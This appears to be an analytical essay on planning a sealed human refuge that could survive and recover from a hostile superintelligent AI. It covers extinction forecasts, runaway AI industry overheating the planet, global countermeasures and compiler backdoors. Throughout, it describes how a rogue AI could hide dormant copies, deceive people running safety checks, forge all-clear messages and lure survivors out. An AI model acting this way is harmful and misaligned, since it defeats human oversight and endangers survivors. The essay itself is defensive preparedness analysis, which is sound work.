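After the tournament, some participants gave forecasts assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. Extending the period to 2200 raised the superforecasters' figure to 3 percent but the experts' only to 7 percent. The experts apparently expected that an AI that killed everyone would most likely do so within a few decades, which doesn't fit well with an AI that waits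 for centuries.

These figures are weak evidence. The forecasters finished in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, and they suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs.

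Participants who commented on the results complained of low effort, and one recalled a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. Commenters also disagreed about which group to trust. One noted that 42 percent of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Another pointed out that the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive AI training run up to 2024 was $35 million, when GPT-4 had probably already cost about $60 million. Underestimating the pace of AI would tend to make their extinction forecasts too low, but it has little bearing on whether an AI would pursue survivors in the Sahara.

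### Survivors killed by the AI's industry

RAND concluded that extinction was implausible in its three scenarios unless someone intended it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five groups, according to whether the deaths were intended by a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. Many people who expect a superintelligence to leave no survivors have something like the last group in mind.

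The argument in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* begins with an AI that controls the world and wants more of something, such as computing power. The AI builds factories that build more factories, until they cover the land, use up materials that people need, or release so much heat that nobody can live nearby. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and a pandemic eventually dies out, but this kind of industry keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit, and people may die well before then.

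RAND argued that overheating the planet would require intent, because the work would have to be hidden from people who would stop it. That reasoning does not apply to an AI that has already won, since it would have nobody to hide the work from.

How soon this could happen depends on how fast such an industry grows. Robin Hanson, in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged and about every thousand years when they farmed. It now doubles about every fifteen years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from standard data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

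Damon Binder explains his method in an interview, Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could copy itself if labour were free. In a simplified version, suppose that automated factories and robots worth $100 billion can make another $100 billion worth of factories and robots in a year, after paying for materials and repairs. If the AI reinvests all of it, its industry doubles in one year. If it reinvests half, growth is 50 percent a year and doubling takes

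ln 2 / ln 1.5 ≈ 1.7 years

If the factories are also half as productive, growth is 25 percent a year and doubling takes about 3.1 years. Binder thinks that roughly annual doubling holds under conservative assumptions and that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

Growth would probably start more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that robot output doubles about every three years on average and can't rise much faster until new factories open. A shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly thirty times current output, though Epoch expects that limit to rise. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder also objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is.

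Heat gives a rough upper limit on how long people could survive this growth. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so if industry adds a fraction *x* to the heat absorbed from the sun, the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C) rises to about

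288 × (1 + *x*)^(1/4)

An extra 10 percent means about 7°C of warming, and an extra 100 percent about 55°C. Feedbacks such as melting ice would probably add more. The table assumes that the AI's industry starts with today's world energy use and that its energy use grows as fast as its output.

| Doubling time | Years to 7°C of warming | Years to 55°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 13 |
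| 3 years | 28 | 38 |
| 15 years | 138 | 188 |

If the AI's industry started a thousand times smaller, it would need about ten more doublings, which would add only ten years at Binder's rate. The calculation applies to nuclear power and to energy sent down from space, but not to solar power collected on the ground, which mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

The mine would protect its residents better than a village for a while. Heat moves so slowly through rock that walls two hundred metres down would stay cool for centuries after the surface became unbearably hot. But the residents would still need air from above and a way to get rid of the heat from their machines. They could also never leave, so the mine would be of little use for recovery.

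Mining might reach the survivors sooner. An automated excavator digging for copper could break into their tunnels without any AI having decided to attack them. A disused mine has presumably lost its best ore, which makes this less likely, but an industry that doubled every year would soon start mining poorer rock. The government would do better to choose a hill with little in it worth mining.

The AI might stop before all this happened. Several tournament forecasters thought an AI might look for resources in space, where they are far more plentiful. Computers also run better in the cold, so heat would hinder the AI long before temperatures reached 55°C, though a temperature that its machines tolerate could still ruin every harvest. Greenblatt's point that a powerful AI would give up very little by sparing people also applies here.

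That reasoning works best for a single AI with no rivals. In his interview with Forethought, Binder argues that competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back growth, because whoever holds back falls behind. Several AIs competing for power might overheat the Earth even if each would prefer to keep it habitable.

### Staying alive and being able to rebuild

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that people often conflate. In extinction, nobody is left. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but have permanently lost the ability to restore a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people may even be prosperous, but they can no longer influence the future or regain that influence. The paper adds that a disaster, however severe, does not by itself explain how the last scattered groups would die.

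That is a fair demand to make of anyone who predicts extinction, and RAND's study is the most careful attempt to meet it. A critic of reserves only has to show that the AI could find and wreck a handful of unusual sites, even if people in the Sahara or the Papuan highlands carried on as before. Humanity would then have avoided extinction but might still be in an irreversible collapse.

| | A remote village | The mine |
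|---|---|---|
| How it looks to a search | Like thousands of other villages | Unusual, with warm air and perhaps noise from a supposedly empty site |
| Threat to the AI | Very small | Larger, and growing if rebuilding goes well |
| Protection against disease | Distance | A closed door and quarantine |
| Protection against a deliberate attack | Mostly that nobody has a reason to attack | Rock and secrecy |
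| What survives with it | People, farming and fishing skills | Engineers, tools and manuals |

The government could try to give its engineers some of the village's protection. It might settle ten machinists and their families in each of twenty fishing villages, with a few tools that a village would plausibly own. An AI would have trouble telling these villages from the rest, and destroying one would kill only a twentieth of the reserve's skilled people. But the machinists would have no machine shop to practise in, and their children might learn to fish instead of learning the trade. The families would also be exposed to any disease that reached their village.

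Hanson's objection that a small refuge can't keep modern industry going would be weaker if RAND's 800,000 survivors were alive elsewhere, because the refuge's residents would not have to staff a steelworks or repopulate a continent themselves. They would still have to reach some of the other survivors and teach them, which they could do only if the AI had been defeated or no longer interfered with what people built.

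## Evidence on waiting and reconnection

The mine's residents may save their own lives by staying underground, but they can't teach other survivors or restart a power station from there, and they will eventually run out of something they can't make. A reserve meant to help others must therefore reconnect at some point, by resuming trade, data exchange or ordinary contact.

Opening the door removes most of the mine's protection at once. The site is no longer secret, strangers can talk to the custodians, and goods from unknown factories come in. The residents will also want to believe that it is safe to open the door, because many will have waited years to go outside or see their families.

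The danger continues after the first day. Suppose that each delivery, visitor or computer file has a one in a thousand chance of bringing in something that ruins the reserve. After a thousand of them, the chance that at least one has done so is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

Two hundred people who went back to ordinary trade would probably reach a thousand within months.

### Removing the AI before restoring services

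Gruetzemacher's plan separates containing an AI from neutralizing it. Containment stops the AI from operating freely, for example by cutting off its networks or power. Neutralization ensures that it can't come back. If governments restore services after containment but before neutralization, he expects the danger to return to nearly its previous level. The danger could also be greater than before, since the AI would have learned from its first attempt.

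It would be hard to know when the AI had been completely neutralized. It might have hidden copies of itself before it lost its freedom, and those copies might stay dormant until people relaxed. The networks would look equally quiet whether the AI was gone or hiding. Meanwhile, the shutdown would keep harming people who needed refrigerated medicine or pumped water, so the pressure to switch systems back on would grow every week.

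Accidents may be easier to clear up. If many AI systems have gone out of control because of how they interact, disabling whatever lets them coordinate might be enough. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a "safe mode" for checks before they return to normal work. A hostile AI, however, could try to deceive the people doing the checks or persuade them to stop early.

A country could avoid relying on those checks by keeping some restrictions forever. For instance, it could restore electricity but leave its computers disconnected from one another. Gruetzemacher thinks replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone. He doubts anyone would do it unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's existence.

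Computers sealed in the mine before the AI appeared would be useful for such a replacement, because they might be among the few machines it had never had a chance to alter. But a mine could store only enough of them to equip perhaps a few control rooms, and a country would need new factories to make the rest. Those factories would also run on computers, and someone would have to decide whether to trust them.

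### RAND's three global countermeasures

The residents may be waiting for governments to defeat the AI, so what governments could do matters. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures against an AI that has spread around the world. Vermeer chose measures that could reach the whole globe and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

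One is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a single warhead would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

(150,000,000 × 0.1) / 100,000 = 150 warheads

Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and nobody could be sure how much damage the pulses would do without setting them off. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and fire back. The pulses would probably also wreck power grids that people needed, and might leave the AI's shielded robots working.

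Rock would shield the mine's equipment from the pulses, unless a long cable to the surface picked them up. The mine's spare motors and radios might then be worth more than anything left above ground. The pulses are one of the few countermeasures that, if they worked, would both weaken the AI and make a reserve more valuable.

Governments could also try to shut down the internet by disrupting the systems that direct traffic or physically disconnecting the exchanges where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 exchanges and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but that a capable AI might find other routes. A shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it, and people would have to organise the eradication without the internet.

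Vermeer's last option is to release other software against the AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would search computers for the rogue AI and remove it. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the other two measures, but they don't exist yet. A hunter/killer AI that people could fully control might be too constrained to win, but without those constraints it might go rogue too.

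These tools could also make reconnection dangerous after a victory. Ideally, the vermin would have a built-in off switch, but Vermeer says designers might leave it out because the rogue AI could exploit it. The residents might then come up to find the AI gone but every network full of programs built to spread and survive. They would have good reason to keep their air gap even though nobody was attacking them.

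Vermeer concludes that existing measures are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of many resources before anyone detects it. This suggests that *r*, the yearly chance in the delay model that something stops the AI, is low once the AI has spread that far.

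But the study deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and plans that countries had agreed on beforehand. Vermeer thinks such planning could make other responses possible. Gruetzemacher agrees with much of this, but he peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

### Software from before the disaster

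Suppose the AI really is gone and engineers want to restart a water company's computers. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed why it might not be enough for them to check the source code, the text that programmers write, for anything suspicious.

Thompson's example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. He altered one so that whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password of his own. He then made it recognise its own source code as well, so that it put both alterations into every new copy of itself. He could then delete the alterations from the source code, and anyone reading it would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler would produce another altered compiler.

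Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not write entirely themselves. He added that such tricks are harder to find in lower-level code, and that one in microcode, a processor's most basic built-in instructions, would be almost impossible to detect.

Something similar reportedly happened to a programmer called Mike Stute, whose account appears on a web page by the computer scientist David A. Wheeler. Stute spent 15 days trying to remove unwanted behaviour from a program before he realised that the compiler was putting it back. He and his colleagues rebuilt the compiler from its source code, but the problem returned because a former graduate student had altered the compiler to reinfect itself. This is one man's recollection, so we can't use it to estimate how often attackers get back into systems that people think they have cleaned. But it shows how a careful clean-up can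 fail when the tools used for it are compromised.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a partial answer from an idea by the programmer Henry Spencer. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, and the engineers have its source code and a second, unrelated compiler. They then:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the suspect's source code, which gives them a new compiler.
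2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The machine code of the compiler from step 1 will differ from the suspect's, because the second compiler translates things in its own way. But the step 1 compiler should still behave as the source code describes, so its output in step 2 should match the suspect exactly unless the suspect contains Thompson's alterations, which the output will lack.

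Wheeler proved that the method works if certain assumptions hold, and tried it on four compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted. One assumption is that the second compiler contains nothing that would affect the test. The engineers can choose that compiler after the attack, so the attacker would have had to guess their choice or corrupt every candidate. A superintelligence couldn't invalidate the proof, but it could try to make one of the assumptions false. The check is therefore a fairly good example of the safeguards Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope for.

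A match shows only that the compiler does what its source code says. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* stresses that the source code itself could still be malicious. Programmers have held contests to write code that looks innocent but does something else, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at this than the winners. Source code printed before the AI existed would therefore be much safer than source code found on a surviving computer.

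Chips are harder to check. Engineers would have to compare each chip's tiny structures, which normally contain small defects, with designs that manufacturers often keep secret. Even if one chip passes, others in the same box may not be safe. Wheeler mentions an X-ray technique that may be able to examine a whole chip without destroying it, but a mine is unlikely to have the equipment.

The engineers also need a second compiler that is really different from the first. In the first public use of the method that Wheeler knows of, apart from his own, developers rebuilt a small compiler called GNU Mes on three operating systems and got identical results. But all three builds used versions of the same compiler, GCC, so Wheeler thinks they added only limited confidence. An alteration common to all three versions could have gone unnoticed.

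The mine should therefore store several unrelated compilers, computers from different manufacturers, and exact records of how each program was built before it is sealed. Wheeler had trouble reproducing one company's compiler even with the company's help, because distributors don't always keep such records. He also advises doing the check on isolated machines that run nothing else, which the mine would already have. Its engineers could check their stored software and print a short digital fingerprint of each program. People outside could compare these with the fingerprints of their own copies, so the engineers could help them without connecting the mine to anything.

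### What waiting does to the stores

All this checking takes time, and the reserve becomes less useful while it waits. Under a 1948 law, the United States kept machine tools in reserve for its industry to use in another war. A well-greased lathe can last for decades, but factories adopt other machines, and after thirty years the reserve may hold tools that no current production line can use.

This kind of obsolescence would matter less to the mine, because industry outside might have collapsed instead of advancing. An old manual lathe could even be better than a modern one, since it has no software to check. But it is useful only if someone still knows how to run it and replacement parts fit.

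The loss of skill may be more serious. Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. When the government needed more of it after years without production, the factory had closed, many experienced workers had left and the records were incomplete. Engineers rebuilt the process, but at first the product was not good enough. They eventually found that the original workers had unknowingly depended on an impurity that modern cleaning removed.

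Keeping a small production line running would have solved that problem. Better manuals would not have, because they could not have recorded something nobody knew. The residents should likewise make bearings and antibiotics regularly, even when they have plenty in stock. This uses up raw materials, so a reserve that maintains its skills will run out of supplies sooner than one that keeps everything in storage.

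The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in a mountain in Arctic Norway, shows that a reserve can work. It stores duplicate seeds for collections worldwide. A research centre lost access to its seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war, and in 2015 it withdrew some of the seeds it had stored in the vault. It grew them in Lebanon and Morocco and later returned fresh seed to the vault.

Those seeds were useful because the centre still had scientists, fields and two countries to work in. It could also replace the seeds it had taken, which matters because seeds slowly die in storage. Svalbard depends on continuing exchange with the outside world, which a sealed mine would not have. The mine's residents could grow fresh seed under lamps, but only for as many kinds of crop as they had room for.

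### Choosing a date

The simplest policy is to end the reserve's isolation on a fixed date. This requires only a calendar, which the AI can't forge as it might forge an all-clear. Choosing the date involves a tradeoff, because a longer wait makes it more likely that the AI will be gone but leaves the reserve less useful.

Suppose that the AI has a 0.05 chance per year of being defeated, and that the reserve loses 3 percent of its remaining usefulness every year. Coming out too early counts as complete failure. The expected usefulness of the reserve if it opens after *t* years is then

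(1 − *e*^(−0.05*t*)) × *e*^(−0.03*t*)

| Year of opening | Chance that the AI is gone | Usefulness left | Expected usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The best date to reconnect is just before year 20. If the AI's yearly chance of defeat is half as large, the best date moves to about year 24 and the expected usefulness falls to 0.22. A government could therefore choose a fairly good date without knowing the odds precisely, but if the odds were poor, the expected usefulness would be low even on the best date.

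These calculations assume that the mine will last. If the AI finding and destroying it is included as a yearly hazard of 0.05, the best date is earlier, at about year 10.

If the government writes down a reopening date beforehand, the AI can read it. The residents could instead roll dice to choose a year after the door is shut, and keep the result to themselves. This stops the AI from preparing for a particular day, but it helps little if the AI knows where the mine is and can leave a camera outside.

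When the scheduled opening day comes, some residents will want to postpone it, either because the radio is full of bad news or because it is silent. If they may postpone whenever they feel uneasy, they are in effect deciding when to open based on evidence.

### Waiting for evidence

Reconnecting based on evidence lets the residents come out early if the danger passes quickly and stay inside if it doesn't. They need a way to observe the outside, a standard for deciding, and people whose judgement the AI can't influence. Somani and colleagues point out that there are still no agreed, clear thresholds for declaring a loss-of-control emergency. Agreeing on a threshold for declaring one over would presumably be even harder.

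Quiet is poor evidence by itself. Suppose that the residents initially give a 50 percent chance that the AI is gone, 30 percent that it is active and careless, and 20 percent that it is hiding well enough to pass any test they can run. They then run a hundred tests and find nothing. That rules out the careless AI, but the chance that it is gone rises only to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71

Another thousand tests of the same kind would not change the figure. Somani and colleagues mention the related problem that today's models may behave differently in tests than in use.

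The residents would learn more by checking whether an AI could be operating than by watching how it behaves. An AI can easily stay silent, but it can't run a large computing centre without power and cooling, and such a centre is hard to hide from someone standing next to it. A scout could visit the nearest power stations and see whether they were running, who was running them and what they supplied. This wouldn't find a dormant copy on a disconnected disk, so finding no sign of an operating AI would justify trading with the neighbours but not reconnecting to their computers.

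A scout who returns could bring back a forged message or an honest mistake. The people in the mine could send out scouts who agree to stay away for a year and leave written reports at an agreed place. Two scouts who went in different directions and never met would be harder to fool with the same story. But anyone the AI caught could tell it where the mine was, and the AI could write the reports itself.

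Evidence-based rules can also fail by never letting anyone out. If a single unexplained signal means another five years underground, an AI could keep the residents inside by sending one every few years. The residents might set a latest opening date to prevent this. Engineers make a similar choice when they decide what safety equipment does if it fails. Gruetzemacher wants emergency cut-offs for AI to leave systems disconnected by default, which is sensible for a data centre, but a mine with limited food that stays disconnected will eventually starve its residents.

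### Never reconnecting

A reserve that never reconnects can't be fooled by a false all-clear. But it would have to raise enough children to carry on, and two hundred people could support themselves indefinitely only by farming with simple tools. Even if the community lasted, it would have little prospect of helping anyone else.

The policy makes more sense if it applies only to some kinds of contact. The residents could let people and raw materials in but refuse outside computers and data forever. They can test a steel bar by cutting and bending it, but a motor with a built-in controller may work perfectly for years and then stop. They could still send knowledge out on paper. This resembles Gruetzemacher's suggestion of leaving networks disconnected after the power comes back, but on a scale one community could enforce.

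| Policy | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect on a date | A secret date and the discipline to keep to it | The AI is still there, or left long before and the reserve decayed for nothing |
| Reconnect on evidence | Physical inspection, scouts, authentic messages | A false all-clear, or doubts that never end |
| Never reconnect | A self-sustaining community | Slow loss of people and skills, with no help to anyone outside |
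| Never reconnect computers, but trade in other things | Goods the residents can inspect, and a rule that their children will also keep | Persuasion, hidden devices, pressure to modernise |

### Which policy suits which AI

If the AI still depends on human workers, the residents should use evidence to decide when to open the reserve, and lean towards opening it early, before the AI can replace those workers. Engineers from the reserve who can run a grid by hand might then help governments cut the AI's power without causing months of blackouts in cities. The residents would lose that chance if they stayed isolated until a fixed date twenty years away.

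Coming out early is also risky, because an AI that still depends on people would need these skills. It might have much more reason to employ the mine's forty electrical engineers than to kill them, possibly through a respectable company they had no cause to suspect. Before taking any job, they would need to find out whose machines the electricity would power.

A partly independent AI may control one region and be absent from another. In that case, the people in the mine would do best to use physical evidence about their own area to decide when to open, keep their computers isolated indefinitely, and trade first with people close enough to visit. A second reserve should stay closed in the meantime. If the first were harmed, people in the second could learn from it, provided they could observe the outcome without having to trust a message.

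A self-sufficient AI that has won would probably be easy to detect, because it would have little reason to hide its factories unless it wanted to lure the residents out. If the residents can see its industry growing, no date for coming out is safe, and they can only stay isolated and hope that something else stops the AI or that it loses interest in them. If people or a rival AI have defeated it, the residents can come out once they have good physical evidence of its defeat, but they should expect hidden copies to remain. One copy with access to working factories might be enough to start again, so it would be worth banning connections to surviving computers until people had built new ones from parts they could check.
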